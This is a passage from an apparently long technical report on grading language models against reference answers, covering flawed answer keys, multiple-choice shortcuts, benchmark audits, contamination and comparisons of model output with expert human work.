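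Even a perfect matcher rejects a correct answer that differs from everything in the key. Feng and colleagues examined yes-or-no grading of 624 answers against references and found 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but the reference gave only the end.

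The problem also occurs in mathematics, where answers seem more definite. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). It omits infinitely many other solutions, such as (9, 2), which works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution, but GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it had instructions to treat the reference as correct.

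These results don't necessarily conflict with the near-human agreement that Chandak and colleagues report, because the two studies used different standards. Chandak and colleagues' human graders compared responses with the reference answers, and the analysis kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer. Such tests show that a language model can compare a response with a reference answer. Feng and colleagues' annotators looked up the facts instead, so their figures also reflect flaws in the reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset had marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it had marked correct were wrong.

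A common remedy is to write several reference answers and let an output match any of them. BLEU has allowed this from the start. It counts an n-gram that occurs in any reference, and its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output. For the Berlin Wall question, a second reference might read "The Berlin Wall came down in November 1989". The correct reply now matches in four of its seven words instead of one, but the wrong reply still matches in four of five, so word overlap still ranks the wrong reply first. Extra references are much more useful to a matcher, which can accept an output if any one of them means the same thing.

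Lists of reference answers work best when there are few correct answers, as with a person's alternative names. They can't cover an open question, or the infinitely many pairs in the Omni-MATH problem, where the author should write a condition instead. Each extra answer also takes skilled work. If an expert needs half an hour to write one and a colleague needs half an hour to check it, at $100 an hour each, two extra answers for each of 500 items cost $100,000. Papineni and colleagues call reference translations a "one-time startup expense", which is fair when the same text stays in use for years. But each added answer can also go out of date.

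A cheaper approach is to add missing answers to the key as models produce them. Because nearly all the errors in the 624 answers were correct answers being rejected, an evaluator can accept the matches and have an expert check only the outputs that failed. If one is correct, the expert adds it to the key and the evaluator rescores the earlier models. Every new model then needs some human grading, though probably less each time as the key grows. Another option is a grader that looks up facts when no reference matches. Feng and colleagues built one that cut the points lost by correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08 but raised the score for wrong answers from 0.03 to 0.07.

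### Questions designed for easy comparison

Test makers can avoid most of the difficulty of comparing answers by using multiple-choice questions. Only one letter is acceptable for each question, so exact match works almost perfectly. Frederick J. Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick and objective alternative to grading essays, and language model benchmarks use it for the same reason.

The change also makes the task easier. The model only has to pick out the right answer rather than produce it, and it may be able to do that without understanding the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose between the options in several benchmarks without ever seeing the questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, it chose correctly 41% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, which has two options, and 93% on GoldenSwag,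 which other researchers had filtered to reduce such shortcuts.

This shows that the options contain clues, but not that ordinary models rely on them. Without the special training, the same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Chandak and colleagues gave one model the same MATH problems with and without answer options, and checked how well its multiple-choice results predicted whether its free answers were correct. Agreement was low, with a Scott's pi of 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options.

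In another version, the model saw one option at a time and had to accept the right one and reject all the others. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, but agreement on individual problems was still poor, at 0.43. Two methods can therefore produce almost the same average but differ on which problems the model can solve.

Rankings also change when models answer freely instead of choosing from options. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably, while several GPT models rose. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20% and the best model tested reached only 60%, so the benchmark was further from its ceiling than multiple-choice scores had suggested. For 17 models, the total cost of generating free answers and matching them to the references was about the same as that of multiple choice, or lower. This is because models tend to write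 more when they see options, working out an answer and then going through the choices.

Chandak and colleagues still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer-matching scores. A model can't use persuasive wording to get a wrong option letter marked correct, so a high score on matching but not on multiple choice would be a reason for suspicion.

Multiple-choice tests are hard to convert to open-ended ones because a question like "Which of these is a cause of inflation?" has many correct answers without its options. When Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several answers, they lost more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. Asking question writers for short, indisputable answers from the start, as was done for the benchmark SimpleQA, avoids this loss, but it also skews a test towards subjects where such answers are common.

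Some benchmarks have expert answers but still grade models by multiple choice. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 replies from Korean fire-safety officials to questions from the public. In one, an official explains how to measure a floor's area when deciding whether it legally counts as windowless, and cites the decrees that apply. The benchmark uses these replies to test whether search software finds the right regulations. To score the models' own answers, it uses 3,395 multiple-choice questions written by GPT-4o, one of which asks only which definition of floor area to use. Multiple choice lets the researchers withhold a regulation and check whether the model picks "cannot be answered", but it doesn't test whether a model could write the official's reply.

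Reducing an open task to a short reference answer can also make the comparison meaningless. Ballon and colleagues found 115 problems in Omni-MATH that require a proof, although the reference answer may state little more than that the claim is true. In one case, GPT-5 supplied a proof and the grader marked it wrong for not matching the reference. Another 54 problems require an estimate and award points for closeness. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 points out of 20 under the problem's own rule, but the grader marked it incorrect because it wasn't the exact number.

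## Keeping reference answers correct and current

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly gives the wrong score when the reference answer is wrong. Auditors who rechecked well-known benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found faults in between a few percent and more than 40% of the items, including in tests that experts had written and reviewed.

### How reference answers fail

Some reference answers are wrong from the start. One question in SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, describes a person with 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they have. The reference answer was 2 until *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) changed it to 14.

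Sometimes the question itself is faulty and has no correct answer or more than one. A problem in GSM8K, another arithmetic dataset, starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. Vendrow and colleagues removed such questions because many were hard to fix.

Scoring can also depend on a requirement that the question leaves out. This is common in programming benchmarks, where hidden unit tests (short programs that run the submitted code and check the results) replace the reference answer. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, asks for a change that lets a tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task. A correct solution that uses a different name therefore fails, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out.

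A correct answer can go out of date when a law or a medical guideline changes. In the sciences, a new result can undermine an old question. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, include this among the 19 kinds of defect in their audit of Humanity's Last Exam.

Contamination leaves the reference answer correct, but a match with it then proves little.

### What errors do to a score

Suppose that a share e of the items have wrong reference answers, and that a model answers a share b of items correctly, whether or not their references are right. If the model never reproduces a wrong reference, it gets credit only for its correct answers to the other items:

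observed score = b(1 − e)

If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores 90%, one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 85.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81%. The gap between the last two shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but their order stays the same.

If 10% of the references are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 30% loses only 3 points, so the errors do little harm while a test is new and hard. They matter much more when accuracy is near 100%. If 5% of the references are wrong and the model's true accuracy is 95%, it appears to fail 9.75% of the items, and more than half of those failures are on items with wrong references.

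Vendrow and colleagues cleaned subsets of fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already scored very well. In most of them, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. But on most of the cleaned tests, no leading model of early 2025 answered every question correctly. Developers who had blamed their models' last few percent of failures on errors in the answer key had overlooked real weaknesses.

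The formula changes if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key. If it does so on a share g of the affected items, then:

observed score = b(1 − e) + ge

Outdated reference answers can make g large. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a test of tax law predate a reform. An older model that gets 90% of the other items right, and gives the old answer to 90% of the outdated ones, scores 90%. A newer model that knows the current law and is right 95% of the time scores only 85.5%, because its correct answers to the outdated items are marked wrong.

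The share of wrong reference answers also rises when a test keeps only the questions that models fail. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Discarding every question the models get right leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

### What audits have found

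FrontierMath's builders estimated from a sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the set, and the corrected version appeared in June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

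Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes these as "small but critical errors" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar, as the first formula predicts when wrong references affect all models alike. If all 147 errors made it impossible to get credit for the true answer, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the old version. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version's main set. The old scores were still fairly reliable for comparing models, but probably a poor measure of how good each one was.

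Several audits of Humanity's Last Exam have produced different results. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and a team of experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with 29% of the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) gives the number of questions as 321. The literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

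The exam's organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They considered this normal for difficult material, since physicians often disagree about complex cases. They also noted that the figure depends on how many reviewers must disagree with an answer to flag the question.

Both numbers only approximate the error rate, because a published paper can be wrong or describe slightly different conditions from those in the question, and a dissenting expert can be mistaken. But if the true rate were between 18% and 29%, a model that always answered correctly would score between 71% and 82% on these subjects.

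Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 public questions, kept 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain. The share repaired or set aside, almost three quarters, is not an error rate, because many items were labeled uncertain when nobody available could settle them. The change in scores is more informative. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points on the items with a wrong question or answer. If nearly all of the gain came from those items, they make up roughly a quarter of the test. The auditors work at Alibaba, which develops models that take the exam, but their estimate is close to those of the other two reviews.

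Errors in software tests are easier to demonstrate, because an engineer can run a correct solution and see it fail. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix an earlier benchmark. It had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from that benchmark, and kept 500. In 2026 it re-examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. OpenAI reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

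OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks. If all the others are sound, 16% of the 500 tasks are flawed and the maximum score would be around 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

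A pass rate of 80.3% would be impossible if 30% of the tasks couldn't be passed, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. This is partly because tests can be too lax as well as too strict. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. These errors raise scores, so the formula with e alone doesn't apply to them.

### An audit step by step

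Physicians' time is expensive, so an audit of a medical benchmark has to use it sparingly. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) examined MedCalc-Bench, in which models read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as a risk of stroke. Scripts, rather than physicians, produced the reference answers, using the relevant facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the notes.

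*Models flag items.* The researchers gave a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the notes, the question, the existing answer and a record of how the benchmark's makers had derived it. The model, which could search the web for the official scoring rules, reviewed each of the 1,047 test items five times. The researchers flagged the 279 items (26.6%) in which the model found a clinically meaningful error in at least four of its five reviews. In one, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. Another asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. A physician checked seven of the flags and agreed with all of them.

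Next, five copies of the same model recalculated each score from the notes and the question, without seeing the existing answer. They could also reply that the notes held too little information. The researchers generally accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed. The copies reached agreement on 887 items. The new answer differed from the old one by more than 5% on 220 of those, and on another 66 the copies agreed that the score could not be calculated. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test, close to the rate from the first step.

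Three physicians then worked through 50 of the items with the largest disagreements, mostly without seeing either answer. Their answers matched the recalculated answers in 37 cases and the original answers in 10.

The physicians did 50 calculations instead of 1,047, on the items where their work was most likely to change the answer key. As a result, most of the new key depends on one model's judgement. Even in the reviewed cases, the recalculated answer differed from the physician's about a quarter of the time. Some of those mismatches may be the physician's mistake, since only one physician saw each item.

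Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original key, 16 to 23 points lower than when Ye and colleagues graded them with the revised key. The errors also harmed training. The researchers trained one copy of a small model to match the original answers and another to match the recalculated answers. On the physicians' 50 items, the copy trained to match the recalculated answers scored about 52%, compared with about 38% for the other.

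### How far models can be trusted to find the errors

Nearly every recent audit starts with questions on which models disagree with the answer key, but how reliably this disagreement indicates an error varies greatly. In a December 2026 study of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, Liang Yue and Eric Vance looked for questions on which twelve models from three developers all chose the same answer and the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they found 69 such questions among 5,406. Expert reviewers and the researchers resolved 63 of the 69, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61.

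In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions when a majority of models gave an answer that differed from the answer key. An automated checker with access to search results examined 998 of the flags, confirming 23.8% as errors in the key and rejecting 65.4% as false alarms. The ten models included several small ones, which are more likely to give the same wrong answer, and majority disagreement is much weaker evidence of an error than unanimous disagreement.

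Stronger models should match a correct reference answer more often than weaker ones do, so *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) treats an answer as suspect when they match it less often. Land and Bikel fitted a statistical model based on this idea to the answers of 114 language models on seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, rather than human reviewers, then judged the items by weighing the judgements of several strong models. It classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The 81% therefore measures agreement between two methods that both depend on the outputs of strong models.

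Another audit made it harder to reject a published answer. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged the published answers to 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer was told to defend each answer it flagged. Of the 136 flags, 125 survived this review. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two or three points but hardly changed their ranking.

| Audit | What triggers a flag | Flags upheld | Who decides |
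|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Vance, in EconoTimes | Twelve models agree on an answer that isn't the key's | 63 of 69, with 6 unresolved | Expert reviewers and the researchers |
| *From Small to Large* | One strong model objects to the key | 125 of 136 | A reviewer told to defend the key |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | A filter examines the task, the tests and failed attempts | 249 of 286 | Five engineers per task |
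| Land and Bikel | Stronger models match the key less often | 81% | GPT-5.4 |
| Berriche and colleagues | Most models disagree with the key | 238 of 998 | An automated checker |

A strict rule gives reliable flags but misses more errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, an earlier expert review by Gema, Leang and colleagues, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed and produced a corrected set called MMLU-Redux. Yue and Vance's test questions included 85 whose answers MMLU-Redux had already corrected. The twelve models were unanimous against the original answer on only 34 of these, so an auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed 60% of the errors.

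An audit triggered by disagreement can't find items on which the models give the same wrong answer as the key, so Vendrow and colleagues call their error counts lower bounds. Correcting only the errors that lower models' scores can even make those scores less accurate.

For example, suppose that 100 items in a test of 1,000 have wrong reference answers. A model answers 90% of the other 900 items correctly. On the faulty items, it gives the true answer to 60 and the same wrong answer as the key to 40. Its true accuracy is 87%, but it scores 85% on the original key because 60 correct answers are marked wrong and 40 wrong answers are marked right. If an audit repairs only the 60 faulty items where the model and the key disagree, the score rises to 91%, which is 4 percentage points too high, compared with 2 points too low before the audit.

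An expert reviewer may also give up a correct answer after seeing a fluent argument from several models that agree, and every such mistake moves the answer key closer to the models' answers. Running the same model several times offers little protection. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, their five agents would all misread a scoring rule in the same way, and a majority vote would not reveal the error.

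The best safeguard is probably to hide the models' answer until the expert has worked out their own. Auditing some unflagged items also helps. The 612 questions in *From Small to Large* included 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve models answered correctly. At most six of the upheld flags can have come from these 60, which suggests that the key contained few errors where the models agreed with it. But the auditor was also a model, and might make the same mistakes as the twelve.

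Auditors should also be free to leave a dispute open. *Theoria* (2026) tests a system that checks written solutions. On nine problems from Humanity's Last Exam, the system accepted an answer that differed from the key, so the researchers asked a panel of four GPT and Claude judges to decide. The panel consistently favoured the accepted answer in two cases and the key in one, and the other six remained ambiguous. Zhai and colleagues labelled unresolved items with the reason for the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it, which lets evaluators report scores without those questions.

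### Leaked answers and private tests

To find out whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received the full details of each task, including the original programmer's solution, and had 15 turns to get the same details from the model it was questioning. A separate model rated how much each reply revealed, and a further check excluded cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original solution or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the identification number.

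Leaks distort scores most when the tests are also flawed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the task description did not specify. Its reasoning mentioned that the real software had gained this parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never seen the solution could have written good code and still failed, so such items favour models that remember the solution over models that code well.

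A model's agreement with wrong reference answers can be a warning sign. In Land and Bikel's study, one model matched the flagged labels 78% of the time, while comparable models did so 38% of the time. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but its answers alone can't show which happened.

Changing the questions is another way to test for memorisation. *None of the Others* (2025) altered multiple-choice questions so that the correct option no longer resembled anything a model could have seen, and every model's accuracy fell sharply. The change may simply make questions harder, so the researchers used both the public MMLU and a private set of university entrance questions, where leaked answers are unlikely to explain a fall.

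Keeping a test private prevents most leaks, but somebody always has access. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it. Testing a commercial model through its developer's servers also requires sending the developer the questions.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could check the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, but they couldn't check most of FrontierMath, and its errors remained until its own maintainers looked. A private test therefore needs a budget for independent auditors. Benchmark Reviews, a scheme in which Epoch AI audits benchmarks and publishes information on their quality, may help. Stewart (2026) announced it in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

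### What upkeep costs

The illustrative test from earlier had 500 items at $1,000 each, and a review took one expert an hour at $100. Having an expert recheck every answer once a year would cost $50,000. If models flagged a fifth of the items and the expert checked only those, the cost would fall to $10,000 plus computing. Some checks need no expert. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, searched a benchmark of 11,545 test cases for identical questions with conflicting answers. They found 60 groups of such questions, and any set of answers that treats identical questions alike must disagree with the key at least 61 times.

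How much work a correction takes depends on what changes. If only the reference answer or the scoring program was wrong, the maintainer can rescore old outputs, provided somebody kept them. In RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of US tax calculations, the program that produced the reference answers failed to apply an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. In one case this turned a tax bill of $703 into a refund of $387. Xiao and Cai restored the rule, which changed 27 of the 300 answers, and regraded existing responses. In another benchmark, they found that the scoring program deleted decimal points, turning $259,487.13 into nearly $26 million. Fixing this raised the scores of three models by more than 80 points each without any change to the reference answers.

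If the question changes, the old outputs no longer answer it. Some legal questions in the same audit omitted tax rates needed to answer them. Adding the rates is simple, but every model then has to be rerun on the test.

Corrected answer sets also need version numbers, because scores from different versions aren't comparable. Ye and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had probably used the original MedCalc-Bench answers for scores it published in January 2026, which made its models look weaker than they were. Correcting a benchmark also doesn't correct copies of its items elsewhere. Land and Bikel traced mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro to later benchmarks that reused the items.

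When a correct answer changes with time, the cheapest solution is to put a date in the question, such as "What was the tax threshold on 1 May 2026?", which fixes the answer permanently. But after a few years the item tests knowledge of history and no longer shows whether a model is up to date. The alternative is to record when each answer took effect and have someone review it whenever the source changes. If a tenth of the items in the illustrative test depend on current law, reviewing each of them once a year costs $5,000. Outdated answers may be a small part of the problem in some fields. In *From Small to Large*, 60 of the upheld flags concerned questions on which the leading models disagreed. The auditor had classed only two of those 60 answers as outdated and 39 as ambiguous or flawed.

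Replacing items is the most expensive part of upkeep because each new item costs at least as much as the original. Replacing a fifth of the illustrative test every year would cost $100,000. The maintainer also has to run some older models on the new items to check whether a change in scores comes from the questions rather than the models.

Mathematics benchmarks can now include new problems without anyone writing reference answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so there is no reference answer to get wrong or leak. This avoids the expense of writing answers, but testing is expensive. At up to $300 per problem, running one model on the whole set can cost $20,400. The best of the first five models solved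 3% of the problems. Contamination is still possible because parts of a solution may already be in the literature, and later models can learn a full proof once someone publishes it.

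## When a human-written answer is not the best standard

Auditing an answer key can remove mistakes, but it doesn't improve answers that are correct but mediocre. This hardly matters for a date or a sum, which is either right or wrong, but it matters a lot for translations, summaries, medical advice and business documents, where acceptable answers differ widely in quality and the model's answer may be better than the human-written reference.

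### Mediocre references

Machine translation offers the best evidence because its researchers have people grade the human references as well as the machine outputs. At the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), annotators score both against the source text, so a machine translation can score higher than the reference.

An early experiment showed that the most accurate reference isn't always the most useful one. Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the original, a style called translationese, and word-overlap metrics such as BLEU then give higher scores to machine output in the same style. For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) had linguists rewrite two sets of German references as freely as they could without changing the meaning. Raters gave the rewritten versions 81 or 82 points out of 100 for accuracy,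 compared with 85 and 87 for the originals. But BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems was closer to that of human judges with the rewritten references. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, rose from 0.72 to 0.79 with one set and from 0.76 to 0.77 with the other. The gains are small and come from one language pair, and a grader that compares meaning should benefit less from such rewriting.

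References for news summaries used to be much worse, mainly because nobody had written them as references. The CNN/DailyMail dataset used the bullet points that accompanied articles on news sites. XSum used the opening sentence of BBC articles and removed it from the text, so a reference could contain facts missing from the model's input. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful to the article, against 97% of the summaries by the best GPT-3 model. When the overlap metric ROUGE-L scored systems against these references, its ranking had a weak negative correlation with the annotators' ranking for faithfulness (tau was −0.27).

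Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers $4 per article to write better references, and annotators judged 93% of the new summaries faithful. With these references, ROUGE-L agreed much better with human ratings of faithfulness. At that price, 500 new references cost $2,000, so there was little reason to keep using the old ones. But annotators preferred the freelancers' summaries and the GPT-3 model's equally often. Individual annotators had consistent but different preferences, which suggests that no single summary could have served as the correct one.

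Human reference translations no longer reliably outrank machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the WMT evaluations in which annotators had marked every error. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference passages contained at least one error. Many of these errors were minor, but some were wrong names, which metrics are bad at detecting. When Kim and colleagues replaced names in the references with other names, even the two most robust metrics scored translations higher against the wrong reference about a quarter of the time. The swaps could reverse the order of as many as 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems.

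Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the human translation in ten pairs. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5, but into Icelandic the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini 77.6. Some of this variation may reflect the agency rather than the language, because different sponsors paid different agencies. Kocmi and colleagues also point out that the professionals who made these translations may not have edited them as heavily as they would a sworn or published translation.

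*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of that year's translation evaluation and found that translations people wrote from scratch ranked first overall. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth or second, depending on how the scores are averaged. The exact ranks are uncertain because only six of the sixteen language pairs had human translations and systems were not all graded on the same passages. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models overtook translators in 2024 and stayed ahead. Translators have a clearer advantage in languages with little training data. In *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a medical dataset in Tetun, a language of East Timor, human translations averaged 4.43 out of 5 and model translations averaged 4.02.

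Imperfect references can also be more useful than none. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared automated scores with human ones. Language-model graders were best at ranking whole translation systems, but simple metrics that compare the output with a human reference did better on individual passages. The organisers found this second result surprising and could not fully explain it.

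Kanojia and colleagues tried to do without human references by having seven models translate each document and using automated metrics to select the best version. Initially, 154 of the 3,277 selected documents appeared to be in the wrong language, often Russian instead of Kazakh, because the metrics gave fluent text high scores whatever its language. After a language check fixed this, human annotators still scored the selected translations 14 to 17 points below the strongest systems where they came from an open-weight model, compared with at most about two points below where they came from a leading commercial model.

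An automated grader also cannot settle whether human references are out of date. The reference-free grader in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave translations written from scratch an average rank of about 13, while human annotators ranked them first.

### A key to match or a rival to beat

In medicine, an experiment suggests that a single expert's answer can be a poor reference answer. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of health conversations, scores replies against criteria written by physicians. Physicians also wrote replies of their own, and those who worked without AI scored 0.13, where 1 is full marks. A second group could start from replies by OpenAI's models of September 2024, and improved them slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. A third group could start from replies by the models of April 2025, but did not improve them.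 Those replies scored 0.49, and the physicians' versions scored 0.48.

The score of 0.13 probably exaggerates the gap. Physicians don't normally write long chat messages, and grading against a list of criteria rewards covering every point, including some that a busy doctor might leave out on purpose. Each physician also made only one attempt, whereas in the better benchmarks colleagues check and revise the reference answers. The experiment is still a strong reason not to use one doctor's unreviewed reply as the answer key. But physicians also supplied the criteria for a good reply, so the result gives little reason to stop asking doctors what a good reply contains.

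If models can write better answers than experts, an evaluator can still use the experts' answers for comparison rather than as an answer key. Suppose a model's legal memo includes a relevant precedent that a lawyer's memo misses. A grader who uses the lawyer's memo as the key may ignore the extra precedent or even mark it wrong, while a grader who judges which memo is better can prefer the model's. An error in the human answer thus lowers a good model's score in the first case and raises it in the second. A human answer used for comparison therefore doesn't have to be correct, as a key does, but it should be typical of what a competent professional would deliver.

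GDPval uses human work as a rival. In the first results, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that experts rated the deliverables of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. This is further from parity than it looks, because ties count in the model's favour. If a model and the experts were equally good, wins and losses would be equally common, and with a share t of ties:

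win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 + t) ÷ 2

With 10% ties, for example, parity is 55%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, again with human experts as judges. That is above parity unless more than 40% of the comparisons were ties.

The experts judged presentation as well as accuracy. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. A client may care about both, but a win rate combines them, so a reader can't tell how often the figures in a spreadsheet were right. The experts may also have recognised some models by their style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

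The result depends heavily on whose work the model is compared with. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, with experts working alone and with experts using AI on the same 220 GDPval tasks. The same model outputs equalled or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as the unassisted work. The judge was a language model that agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons, so these rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's. But it judged both sets of comparisons, which makes the drop more credible. As more professionals use AI, unassisted work becomes a less realistic standard. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with outputs from increasingly strong models. This would keep the benchmark difficult, but it would no longer measure how models compare with people.

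On most larger projects, professionals' work is still better than the best model's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose almost 39 points in thirteen months, so evaluators shouldn't count on professionals staying ahead for long.

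### Questions without a known answer

A research question can be useful in a test because nobody has answered it. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by Greg Burnham that new benchmarks must give up at least one of four features of the old ones: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and human experts who outperform the models. Reference answers for hard questions depend on the last two, because someone must be able to work out the answer and a grader must be able to compare an output with it.

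In mathematics, one alternative is to have experts read each proof. First Proof, a project by mathematicians, tested four AI systems this way on ten research-level problems in 2026. A correct proof can use a different method from the reference proof, so comparing the two would not have been enough. On one problem, a system used a method that the mathematicians who wrote it had thought of but found too tedious to carry out.

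According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the organisers paid specialists to meet at Harvard for two days and review the solutions. Journals usually take half a year or more to review a proof. With four systems and ten problems, the specialists had up to 40 solutions to read, and another system would have added up to ten more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI-written solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task".

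The experts' verdicts weren't always clear-cut either. The experts passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as journals do when they accept a paper with small revisions. Some solutions were close to that threshold, so the best system's score was "six or seven" out of ten. A reference answer can't remove this difficulty, because graders still have to judge how serious a gap in an argument is.

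A computer can check a proof written in Lean, as with the unsolved problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Nobody has to know the answer or read the proof, but someone has to translate the problem into Lean, which is easy to get wrong.

In 1948, for example, Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n of at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

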